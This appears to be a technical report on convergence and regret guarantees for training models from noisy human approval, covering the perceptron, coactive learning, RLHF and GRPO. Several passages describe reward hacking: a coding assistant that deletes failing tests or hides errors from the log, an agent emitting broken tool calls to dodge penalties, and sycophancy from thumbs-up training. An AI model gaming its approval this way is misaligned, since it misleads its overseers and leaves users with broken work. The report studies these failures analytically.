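# Convergence and Learning Guarantees for Training from Noisy, Partial Human Approval

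## Training from approval, and what a guarantee promises

In training from approval, a machine produces an output, a rater judges it, and the machine changes to get more approval next time. Companies use this method to turn raw language models into chatbots and coding assistants, but its theory is older than these products. The perceptron, a rule for learning to sort examples into two classes, dates from the late 1950s, and researchers soon proved that it would stop making mistakes under the right conditions. Later theorems cover raters who give scores, comparisons or clicks instead of right answers. All of these results depend on conditions that human raters tend to break, because people misread things, disagree with one another, change their minds, and approve work they have only partly seen.

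### The loop

Suppose a coding assistant must install a library and get a program running, and it issues a series of commands. The rater reads only the log, which is the text the commands printed, and either approves or rejects the output. The training procedure then makes approved outputs more probable and rejected ones less probable, and the process repeats with the next task.

The assistant chooses commands according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output. The rater's feedback is the approval signal. The true value of an output is how well it meets the standard that training should serve, which here is whether the program really runs. No step of the training loop measures this directly. The main example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an assistant of this kind that can keep error messages out of the log.

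Companies train commercial chatbots using the same steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT by giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

For the update itself there is a worked case from Cursor, a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit and lets her accept it with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their reward with +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so a reward-maximising policy makes suggestions exactly when p is above 25%. To move the policy in that direction they use the policy gradient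 theorem:

∇V(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, s for the situation, a for the output, π for the policy, R for the reward and V for the average reward the policy earns. For each sampled output, the formula takes the change in θ that would make that output more likely and multiplies it by the output's reward. The average of these products is the direction that increases V fastest. The formula needs outputs from the current policy, so Cursor released a new version and collected new verdicts every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher accept rate. These figures don't show whether the suggestions were correct, because a user can accept a line with a bug in it.

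### Four kinds of approval signal

A yes or no takes the rater the least effort. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists it as the simplest form of rating, easy to collect and interpret. It is also an absolute judgment, since a yes means the output was good enough. But it doesn't show how far the output was above or below that standard, or what the assistant should have done instead. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) leaves feedback that is only right or wrong out of its analysis as too weak, because a learner may have to fail many times on a single example. If only one of a hundred possible commands works, an assistant that is told only "no" after each failure may fail 99 times before finding it.

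Unlike a comparison, a score shows how much better one output is than another. A rater can give 8 to a log with one harmless warning and 2 to a crash. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes scores as much more expressive than comparisons, but often poorly calibrated and more prone to inconsistency between raters. For example, one rater might give a log 6 while another gives the same log 8.

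When raters pick the better of two outputs, they don't have to agree on what a score of 8 means, but their choices don't show whether either output is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models. Asked about the South African president, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and the rater preferred the second. The data would have recorded the same preference if both answers had been wrong and the second had only been more polite. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change any of these probabilities.

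A rater who corrects the learner's commands shows it how to improve them. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) requires only that the rater's version be better than the learner's, not that it be the best possible. In the paper's example, a search engine shows pages A, B, C, D, the user clicks B and D, and the learner infers that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Corrections take more effort and skill than verdicts, since a rater who cannot write a shell command can still reject a log that ends in an error.

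The training formulas preserve these differences. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings by minimizing the squared gap between the predicted reward and the rater's number, which fixes the reward's absolute level. It treats both comparisons and corrections as pairs in which one output is preferred to another, and these pairs do not fix that level. Unlike in an ordinary comparison, the preferred output in a correction can be one the learner would never have produced.

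Pour and colleagues show that, on tasks with several acceptable answers, a learner's errors can depend heavily on the feedback it receives. They construct a set of three candidate rules, each of which may sometimes be wrong, and count how many more errors a learner makes than the best of the three. If each round reveals only one acceptable answer, this excess can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Yes-or-no feedback is weak alone, but if each round also tells the learner whether its own answer was acceptable, some learner keeps the excess to about √(T log T). If each round reveals all the acceptable answers, the excess can stay below a constant.

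### Human-feedback training in outline

Human verdicts are expensive, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to predict them and uses its predictions to train the learner. Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which OpenAI followed for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and tune it further on good answers. They have raters compare pairs of its outputs, then fit a reward model whose scores predict the raters' choices. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number. Finally, they train the policy, which is the tuned language model, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

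Nothing makes the reward model accurate on outputs unlike the ones the raters saw, and a policy trained hard against it can drift towards its errors. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best policy has a closed form: its probability for y is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Take two outputs that start equally likely and whose scores differ by 1. With β = 1 the higher-scored one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other; with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times. An output that the starting policy never produces stays at zero whatever its score.

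For some tasks, a program can judge attempts by matching an answer against a key or running code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and much of its mathematics is the same as for human approval. Cursor's May 2026 account of its Composer 2.5 model describes tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to write it again, and tests determine whether it succeeded. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a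 survey of errors in such programs, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including answers it accepts wrongly.

### Kinds of guarantee

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner can make on any sequence of examples, however long. The perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes when every example vector has length at most R and some linear rule separates the two classes with margin γ, the distance from the rule's boundary to the nearest example.

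Regret is the value a learner loses compared with the best fixed policy. When average regret vanishes, the average loss per round approaches zero, though the learner may never stop making mistakes. For Shivaswamy and Joachims's learner, the bound on average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the corrections are good enough, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

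Convergence concerns where the learner settles. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the average squared slope of the expected return during training for teams of learners. Where the slope is zero, tiny changes to the policy bring no first-order gain, but the policy can be a local optimum with a lower expected return than another policy. Convergence to a global optimum means reaching the policy with the highest expected return, which is provable in simple cases such as a choice between two outputs with known approval rates.

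Convergence rates often contain error terms that further training does not reduce. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) splits its error into three parts. The first falls like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The second falls like √(log M / M), where M is the number of people who judge each question, so going from a hundred judges to ten thousand shrinks it only sevenfold. The third comes from cutting long tasks short. The second part measures distance from the verdict of the whole population, so it does not include misjudgements that everybody shares.

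Sample complexity is the number of rated examples a learner needs to come within ε of the best achievable value. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a bound of order 1/ε for learning with a KL penalty from a fixed dataset, compared with at least order 1/ε² in ordinary reinforcement learning. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as much data in the first case and a hundred times as much in the second. The 1/ε bound requires coverage, meaning that the rated data must include the sort of outputs a good policy would produce.

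Identifiability concerns what unlimited feedback would determine, so where it fails, more data of the same kind will not help. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that if a rater sees everything and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, her choice probabilities determine the value of every sequence of events up to a single added constant. That constant does not affect which policy is best.

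### Convergence to what?

A convergence theorem establishes that learning settles, but whether it settles on good behaviour depends on how the approval signal relates to true value. Suppose the coding assistant can respond to a failing test by repairing the code or deleting the test. Repairs work seven times in ten, and the rater approves exactly the ones that work. Deleting the test leaves a clean log, which she approves nine times in ten. If the assistant deletes with probability p, its average approval is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.7 + 0.2p. This rises with p, so gradient ascent moves p towards 1 from any starting mixture of the two actions. The learner converges to the global optimum of approval, while the share of programs it repairs, 0.7(1 − p), goes to zero.

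*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar case in a Cursor coding agent that learned from users' responses. The pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never brought a negative reward. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

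In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the shift and that the ratings had likely amplified it. The problem was harder to spot because users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it, so one of the main checks on the release was itself a measure of approval. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that found the same pattern under controlled conditions. As optimisation against a reward model grew stronger, the reward model's score could keep rising after the "gold" score, which stood in for true value, had levelled off or fallen.

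### What the classical results assume

Theorems that do promise good behaviour get there by assuming things about the learner and the rater. Five assumptions do most of the work.

- The learner can represent a good rule. Pour and colleagues call this realizability: some rule among the learner's candidates gives exactly the acceptable answers on every example. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), which proves that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks like 1/√n with n examples, comes with a caution that ignoring a misspecified model in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.
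- Verdicts are right, or right on average. The perceptron theorem needs correct labels. Statistical results make do with errors that cancel over many verdicts.
- Raters share one standard. The basic Bradley–Terry model, as Liu and colleagues note, treats every rater as drawing on the same hidden preferences, so a disagreement between two of them counts as noise.
- The standard stays fixed. If the rater tolerates compiler warnings in January and rejects them in June, the best fixed policy may be a poor thing to measure the learner against.
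- The rater sees everything that matters. Lang and colleagues observe that earlier theory took this for granted, while ChatGPT's users give a thumbs-up to answers drawn from web pages they never saw.

The next three sections present the classical results for corrections, bare verdicts and comparisons. Later sections drop the assumptions behind these results one at a time, first by allowing random errors in the verdicts.

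## The perceptron theorem, with correct labels and with corrections

Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron in 1958. After each attempt to classify an example, a rater supplies the right class. Suppose the task is to predict from a log whether a program will run. Each log becomes a vector x of numbers, or features, such as how many warnings it contains and how many tests passed. The label y is +1 if the program runs and −1 if it doesn't. The learner keeps one weight per feature in a vector w, which starts at zero, and predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight. After a correct prediction the weights stay as they are. After a mistake they change:

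w ← w + yx

A rater who says "wrong" reveals the correct label only when there are two classes. With more classes, she rules out just one label, so the Banditron, described in the next section, has to try different labels to learn which is correct.

The algebra is simpler if we multiply each example x by its label y. The signed example a = yx has a positive score w·a when the learner is right. A score of zero or less counts as a mistake, and after each mistake the learner adds a to its weights w. Learning has succeeded when every signed example has a positive score.

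### Why the mistakes stop

Some early statements of the perceptron theorem were so unclear that people doubted it. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, published a proof of about a page from an April 1962 talk. He assumed that some unit vector u separates the examples with a margin γ > 0, meaning that u·a ≥ γ for every signed example a, and showed that the number of corrections is finite from any starting weights. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, start the weights at zero and prove a bound of (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the greatest length of any example. The bound holds for any order of the examples and any number of repetitions.

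The proof bounds the length of w from below and from above.

Each mistake adds some a to w, and u·a is at least γ, so after k mistakes u·w is at least kγ. A vector is at least as long as its component in any direction, so the length of w is also at least kγ.

**Limited growth.** When a mistake adds a to w, the squared length becomes

|w + a|² = |w|² + 2w·a + |a|²

The middle term is zero or negative, because the learner updates only when w·a ≤ 0. The last term is at most R². After k mistakes the squared length is at most kR², so the length is at most R√k.

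Together these bounds give kγ ≤ R√k, so k ≤ (R/γ)². If R = 1 and γ = 0.1, then after 100 mistakes the length of the weight vector must be at least 10 and at most 10, which is just possible. After 101 mistakes it would have to be at least 10.1 and at most 10.05, so a 101st mistake can't happen.

The learner doesn't need to know u or γ, which appear only in the analysis. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that the bound does not depend on the number of features. If R and γ are the same, the bound is the same for a million features as for ten. Halving the margin, however, quadruples the bound.

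*Perceptron* (Yu, 2021) proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes in the worst case than the perceptron theorem's bound. For example, suppose γ = 0.1 and the learner sees a hundred examples with a hundred features, where each example has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If each label is the opposite of what the learner predicts, the learner makes a hundred mistakes. Yet a rule that weights each feature at +0.1 or −0.1, to match the labels, gets every example right with margin 0.1.

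The growth step works only because the learner doesn't change its weights when it is right. Yu gives a counterexample for a learner that adds every example, including those it classified correctly. A simple version has two features and a label that is always +1. The first feature is −2 in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 1 in all other rounds. The second feature is always 1. A rule that uses only the second feature is always right, with margin 1, and the longest example has length √5, so the perceptron makes at most five mistakes. The learner that adds every example builds up almost equal weights on the two features, so (−2, 1) eventually gets a negative score, and the learner errs at every power of two from round 32 onwards. The proof therefore doesn't cover methods that also reinforce approved outputs, such as the policy gradient.

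### A short run, and one wrong label

For the two signed examples (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), the direction that separates them best is u = (1, 1)/√2, which gives each a score of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. So γ² = 0.02. Since R² = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, the bound is 1.64/0.02 = 82 mistakes.

The perceptron makes two mistakes. Its weights start at zero, so the first example scores zero, which counts as a mistake, and the weights become (1, −0.8). The second example then scores −1.6, and adding it gives (0.2, 0.2). Both examples now score 0.04, so the weights don't change again. The bound is so loose here because it allows for the weights lengthening with every update, while in this run the second update cancelled most of the first.

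Now let the rater also show the first example with its label reversed, as the signed example (−1, 0.8). No weights can give both (1, −0.8) and (−1, 0.8) a positive score, so u no longer exists and the theorem says nothing. If the three examples come round in turn, the run looks like this:

| Round | Signed example | Score | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.8) | 0 | (1, −0.8) |
| 2 | (−0.8, 1) | −1.6 | (0.2, 0.2) |
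| 3 | (−1, 0.8), wrong label | −0.04 | (−0.8, 1) |
| 4 | (1, −0.8) | −1.6 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 5 | (−0.8, 1) | 0.04 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 6 | (−1, 0.8), wrong label | −0.04 | (−0.8, 1) |

Rounds 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The learner had a perfect rule after round 2, but it loses that rule each time the wrong label comes up. Making the wrong label rarer doesn't prevent this. Even if the rater labels the first example correctly 99 times for each time she gets it wrong, the wrong label moves the weights from (0.2, 0.2) to (−0.8, 1). The learner then misclassifies the first example the next time it appears, so each isolated wrong label causes one real mistake.

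### A bound that tolerates wrong labels

Freund and Schapire extend the theorem to data that no rule separates. Choose any direction u of length 1 and any γ > 0. For each round i, define the deviation

dᵢ = max{0, γ − yᵢ(u·xᵢ)}

This is how far the example falls short of the margin, and it is zero for an example that clears it. Let D = √(Σdᵢ²), where the sum runs over all rounds. The number of mistakes is then at most

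((R + D)/γ)²

If every example clears the margin, D is zero and the old bound returns.

They prove this by adding features that make the data separable. Each round gets its own private feature, equal to some constant c in that round and to zero in every other. The ideal rule can then use a round's private feature to make up for that round's deviation. The added features increase the squared length of the examples to at most R² + c², and u has to be scaled back to length 1, which shrinks the margin by a factor of √(1 + D²/c²). Applying the original theorem gives at most (R² + c²)(1 + D²/c²)/γ² mistakes, and setting c² = RD minimizes this bound, giving (R + D)²/γ². The real learner has no such features, but it would behave identically with them, because a private feature has zero weight in the only round where it is not zero.

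A wrong label adds a lot to D. If an example has a score of at least γ with its correct label, it has a score of −γ or lower with the wrong one, so its deviation is between 2γ and R + γ. If the rater errs in a constant share η of T rounds, D² is at least 4γ²ηT, so the bound grows in proportion to T.

If the first of the two examples above gets a wrong label in one round out of a hundred, the bound is (9.06 + 2√(0.01T))², which is about 844 after 10,000 rounds and about 43,700 after a million. If the wrong labels are spread out, the actual counts are about 200 and 20,000. In half of these cases the learner was right and the label was wrong, and the other half are real mistakes. The bound can become useless when the wrong labels fall on examples far from the boundary. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the deviation can reach 1.1, and if 1% of labels are wrong in this way, the bound grows by about 1.21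 per round and so exceeds the number of rounds.

This count must include some linear growth, because even a perfect rule disagrees with every wrong label. But the learner can avoid most of the real mistakes if it doesn't rely on its latest weights. In Freund and Schapire's voted perceptron, the learner stores every weight vector it has used and the number of rounds each lasted before the next mistake. It then predicts by a vote in which each vector counts in proportion to that number. When wrong labels are rare, (0.2, 0.2) lasts far longer than (−0.8, 1), so the vote classifies both examples correctly.

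This also gives a guarantee for new examples drawn independently from the same source as the old ones. After one pass through m examples, the chance that the vote gets the next label wrong is at most 2/(m + 1) times the expected value of ((R + D)/γ)². With separable data and R/γ = 10, this limit is 2% after 9,999 examples. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, D² grows with m, so the guarantee levels off at a fixed error. The report later covers how to correct for labels that flip at random, and the shifting perceptron, which deals with the case where no single u stays right.

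### Weights that never settle but stay bounded

In the table above, the weights cycle between two values. The perceptron cycling theorem gives a similar result for every finite set of examples, however badly the labels conflict. If training starts from any weights and each step adds any example from the set whose score is zero or negative, the length of the weights stays below a fixed limit, even if the corrections never end. Yu traces the result to Minsky and Papert in 1969 and to Block and Levin in 1970, and quotes an explicit limit that Amaldi and Hauser proved in 2005.

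This is stronger than the growth step in Novikoff's proof, which allows the length of the weights to grow like √k after k corrections. A finite set of examples eventually runs out of new directions, but an endless supply can produce that growth. If each new example has length 1 and is at right angles to all the earlier ones, k corrections make the weights √k long.

If the weights stay bounded, the corrections cancel out on average. The sum of T corrections is the difference between the final and starting weights, so it is also bounded, and the average correction shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. In the example, the reversed label adds (−1, 0.8) and the true label adds (1, −0.8), which sum to zero. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) uses this property in a sampling method that never converges but whose long-run averages still approach their targets at a rate of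 1/T.

*A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (2026) extends the theorem to a learner that first applies a linear transformation to the scores and then picks an example whose transformed score is approximately the lowest. This learner has fewer updates to choose from than the classical one, which can update on any example with a score of zero or less.

The learner can still be inaccurate. The weights (−0.8, 1) are within the theorem's bound on length, but they misclassify the first example every time the cycle reaches them.

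### A rater who only improves the output

For many tasks, the rater can't supply the right answer but can improve the learner's answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims call learning from such corrections coactive learning. In each round, the learner sees a context x, such as a request, and presents an output y, such as an installation script. The rater returns a better output ȳ, and the learner never sees a score.

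They assume that the true value of an output is linear in known features:

U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y)

Here φ turns the request and the output together into a vector of length at most R, and w* holds the rater's own weights, which the learner does not know. The learner, which they call the preference perceptron, keeps its own weights w, starting from zero. It presents the output with the highest w·φ(x, y) and then updates:

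w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

A guarantee needs some measure of how good the improvements are. Let y* be the best output for the context. Feedback is α-informative, for α between 0 and 1, if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α(U(x, y*) − U(x, y)) − ξ

So the rater closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the output she saw and the best one, minus a shortfall ξ ≥ 0, called the slack. Suppose the learner's script is worth 4, the best script is worth 10, and α = 0.5. A rater who returns a script worth 7 or more needs no slack. If hers is worth 6, the slack is 1, and if she makes the script worse and returns one worth 3, the slack is 4. Any feedback fits the definition if the slack is large enough.

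The theorem bounds the average regret over T rounds, meaning the average of U(x, y*) − U(x, y):

average regret ≤ Σξ/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

The proof has the same two steps as Novikoff's. One step bounds the growth of the weights. The learner chose y because it had the highest score under w, so w·(φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)) is zero or negative. The update has length at most 2R. The squared length of the weights therefore rises by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.

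To measure progress, we take the dot product of w* and the final weights w. Each update contributes w*·φ(x, ȳ) − w*·φ(x, y), which is the rater's improvement U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y). So w*·w equals the sum of the improvements, and it is at most ‖w*‖‖w‖. The improvements therefore sum to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. By the definition of α-informative feedback, they also sum to at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by αT gives the bound.

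This result does not assume a margin. The progress step in the perceptron proof needs each correction to contribute at least γ, and an improvement from 4.00 to 4.01 may contribute less. Without that minimum, the number of corrections may have no limit, but the value lost per round still shrinks.

Suppose α = 0.5 and R‖w*‖ = 1, so that outputs are worth between −1 and 1. The second term is then 4/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 1,600 rounds and to 0.01 after 160,000. If the slack averages 0.02 per round, the first term adds 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and more rounds do not reduce it. Both terms are larger when the rater is less helpful. With α = 0.1, the second term takes 40,000 rounds to reach 0.1, and the same slack adds 0.2.

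The 0.04 is a floor in the bound, and the learner may do better. Part of it may come from our choice of α, which the algorithm does not use. A rater who always closes exactly 30% of the gap needs slack if we set α to 0.5 but none if we set it to 0.3. The bound holds for every α, so we can use the one that gives the lowest result. But some feedback leaves a floor whatever α we choose. If the rater accepts a flawed output unchanged, then ȳ = y and the slack is α times the gap. The bound divides the slack by α, so it includes the whole gap. The weights don't change either, so nothing in that round's feedback stops the learner from presenting the same output again.

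The rater need not improve every output. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove the bound for feedback that is α-informative only on average, over the rater's possible responses to the output in front of her. Both steps of the proof still hold when we take averages, and the result bounds the expected regret. Suppose a rater improves an output by 0.4 with probability 0.9 and worsens it by 0.3 with probability 0.1. Her average improvement is 0.33. If the gap is 0.6 and α is 0.5, she needs an average improvement of 0.3, so she needs no slack even though one response in ten makes the output worse. Averaging doesn't help a rater who makes the same misjudgement every time, because it doesn't change her response.

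In general, no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate. Shivaswamy and Joachims show this with T contexts that share no features and have two possible outputs each. Whichever output the learner chooses, they set the rater's weights so that the other is better by 2/√T. The rater returns the best output every time, but this doesn't help the learner later because no later context uses the same feature. If the contexts and outputs come from a finite list, this construction eventually runs out of features, and the cycling theorem gives a better bound. The possible updates then form a finite set, and each one the learner makes has a score of zero or less, so the length of the weights stays below some fixed B. Replacing 2R√T with B in the proof makes the second term B‖w*‖/(αT), which shrinks like 1/T, though B may be very large.

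Developers rarely update after every response. Waiting k rounds between updates multiplies the second term by √k. In the example above, updating once every hundred rounds raises the number of rounds needed to reach 0.1 from 1,600 to 160,000.

### Experiments with web search, films and robots

The theorem assumes that people's responses contain improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this on records of 16 undergraduates who each answered ten questions with Google. They took every result a student had clicked while working on a question and moved it to the top of the first ranking she had seen. Five assessors judged the results' relevance. By their judgments, the new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the ranking didn't change. The experimenters had reversed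 Google's top ten for a third of the students and swapped the top two for another third. The clicks also gave reliable improvements in these groups.

They then ran the preference perceptron with a simulated user on a Yahoo dataset of search queries, where each page has a relevance rating from 0 to 4. In one experiment the user's preferences followed a linear rule exactly. Regret went towards zero, as the theorem guarantees. It was lower with α = 1 than with α = 0.1, though by much less than the factor of ten in the bound. The simulated user read down the list until it found a good enough improvement, and this was often better than the minimum required at α = 0.1.

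In another experiment the user followed the actual relevance ratings, which no linear rule fits perfectly, and regret levelled off above zero. The same happened in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011), an earlier version of the work in which the user looked through 25 pages instead of ten. The slack term accounts for this remaining regret. The user made no mistakes, but the learner could not represent her taste. Even so, the perceptron did better over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that was retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. The perceptron took about 30 minutes and the support vector machine about 20 hours.

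A test on film recommendations gave similar results. It used a million ratings of 3,090 films by 6,040 people. The film features came from half of the people's ratings, and the test simulated 1,500 recommendations to each person in the other half. When the feedback met the α condition exactly, regret fell substantially within tens of recommendations.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, used the algorithm to teach robots users' preferences for moving objects, such as keeping a knife away from people or water away from a laptop. The robot proposed a path for its arm, and the user either clicked on a better path from a ranked list or corrected a point along the path, sometimes by taking hold of the arm. The study covered 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks.

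Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, and each algorithm's score was the rating of its first choice divided by the best rating available. The preference perceptron started untrained and averaged 0.89 on the grocery tasks and 0.85 on the household tasks over 20 rounds of feedback. A planner with hand-written preferences scored 0.57 and 0.44. A method that treated each correction as if it were the ideal path scored 0.45 and 0.54, because it accumulated examples that contradicted one another.

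Jain and colleagues also had five people train the grocery robot and two train the household robot on ten tasks, giving feedback until they were satisfied. Each task took about three clicks and two corrections on average, and grocery tasks took about five and a half minutes. The grocery users gave their own results average ratings between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5. These figures show that people can train such a robot quickly. They don't measure regret, because nobody knew which path was best by each user's own standard, and a satisfied user stops correcting even if a better path exists.

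The robots were also not guaranteed to meet one condition of the proof. The growth step requires the learner's choice to have the highest score of all possible outputs, including the one the user returns. The robots chose the best path from a sample, so a user who moved the arm by hand could create a path outside the sample that already scored higher under the robot's weights. The update could then lengthen the weights by more than the proof allows.

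### Neural networks

Both theorems need fixed features and a rule that is linear in them, but the features can be complicated. Suppose an output is good if it either fixes the program or reports that it can't, and bad if it does both or neither. No linear rule on those two features gets all four cases right. If we add their product as a third feature and a constant 1 as a fourth, the weights (1, 1, −2, −0.5) classify all four correctly. The margin is 0.2 and the longest example has length 2, so the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. Freund and Schapire apply this idea to very large numbers of features by using a kernel, which computes the scores without listing the features. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) also runs the perceptron over a fixed feature space, and relies on the bound not depending on the number of features.

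A neural network computes features in its lower layers and combines them linearly in its last layer. If developers freeze the lower layers and train only the last one with the perceptron rule, the theorems apply unchanged, with R and γ measured on the features from the frozen layers.

The progress step of the proof fails when all the layers train. In the linear case, a correction on a given example always adds the same vector to the weights, and that vector's inner product with the ideal direction u is at least γ. In a network, the change that an example produces depends on all the current weights. A correction on one example also changes the features of the others, so earlier progress can disappear, and no single u is guaranteed to give a positive inner product with every update. The gap is old. An editor's note to Kesten, in *Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, records that several readers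 had objected to a 1962 analysis of perceptrons with an additional adaptive layer because it had not rigorously proved convergence for a random training sequence.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extend the analysis somewhat beyond linear rules. They translate each correction into a loss, a number that is small for actions like the one the rater wanted. This loss is not convex in the policy's weights, so a learner that only takes steps that reduce it can get stuck at poor weights. They therefore replace it with a convex upper bound. If some setting of the weights keeps the total of these upper bounds to order √T, as they assume, the total regret is at most of order √T/α. This assumption fails for the preference perceptron, where the general argument gives a bound that grows like T and so rules out nothing. They recover the √T bound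 only by using the linear proof. The general argument doesn't cover deep networks, because the usual losses aren't convex in their weights either.

Freezing the lower layers restores the proof, but the guarantee then depends on what the features can distinguish. If a repaired program and a deleted test leave logs with identical features, every linear rule gives them the same score. Their correct labels differ, so the learner always gets one of them wrong and never stops needing corrections.

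## Learning when the rater only says good or bad

A correct label or an improved output shows a learner what it should have done, but a verdict of "good" or "bad" only evaluates what it did, so the learner has to explore. If the coding assistant always installs a library the same way, it can't learn from the rater's verdicts that another way works better. The learner also has to assign credit. When the rater rejects a log that ten commands produced, the learner isn't told which command caused the failure.

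*Associative Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple version of the problem that needs exploration but almost no credit assignment. The learner chooses between two actions. Each verdict depends only on the action just taken, which has a fixed probability of approval in each situation.

### Turning verdicts into labels

Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973), in *Punish/Reward*, taught a learner to play blackjack by turning wins and losses into labels for its decisions. The learner was a single threshold element, which, like the perceptron, decides by a weighted sum of its inputs. After a win, it adapted as though every decision it had made in the game was correct, and after a loss, as though the opposite of each decision was correct. It started with no knowledge of the game or its object, and it came close to the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out. The paper also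 gives a mathematical model of this kind of learning, which predicted the speed of adaptation well even though blackjack doesn't fit its assumptions perfectly.

The method treats a punished decision as evidence for the opposite one, but both may be poor. Suppose that with a certain hand, taking another card wins 40% of the time and standing wins 20%. A player that always takes a card loses 60% of these games, so 60% of its lessons favour standing. If it always stands, 80% of its lessons favour taking a card. Suppose the player takes a card with probability p, and p drifts towards the share of lessons that favour taking one. That share is 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p), which equals p at about 0.57. The player settles there and wins 31% of these games, when it could win 40% by always taking a card.

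### The associative reward-penalty rule

Barto and Anandan (1985), in *Pattern-Recognizing Stochastic Learning Automata*, dealt with this by making the choice random and giving less weight to punishment. Neville and Stonham (1996), in *Adaptive Critic for Sigma-Pi Networks*, write out the update. The element takes action y = 1 with probability p = σ(w·x), where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise takes action y = 0. It then changes its weights:

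w ← w + η(y − p)x if the rater approves

w ← w + λη((1 − y) − p)x if she disapproves

Here η is the learning rate and λ, between 0 and 1, is the penalty coefficient. As in the blackjack player, the target is the action just taken if the rater approves and the other action if the rater disapproves.

For the blackjack hand above, if x is a single constant input of 1, the average change in w is η times

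0.2p(1 − p) + λ(0.8(1 − p)² − 0.6p²)

With λ = 1 this is zero at p = 0.57, as before. With λ = 0.05 the resting point rises to 0.87, and with λ = 0.01 to 0.97. Barto and Anandan proved that the same holds in general. If the learning rate shrinks over time at a suitable pace, the weights converge with probability 1, and the element favours the better action for every input. A small enough λ brings the probability of the better action as close to 1 as we like. This guarantee is called ε-optimality. For any fixed λ above zero, the element still chooses the worse action some of the time.

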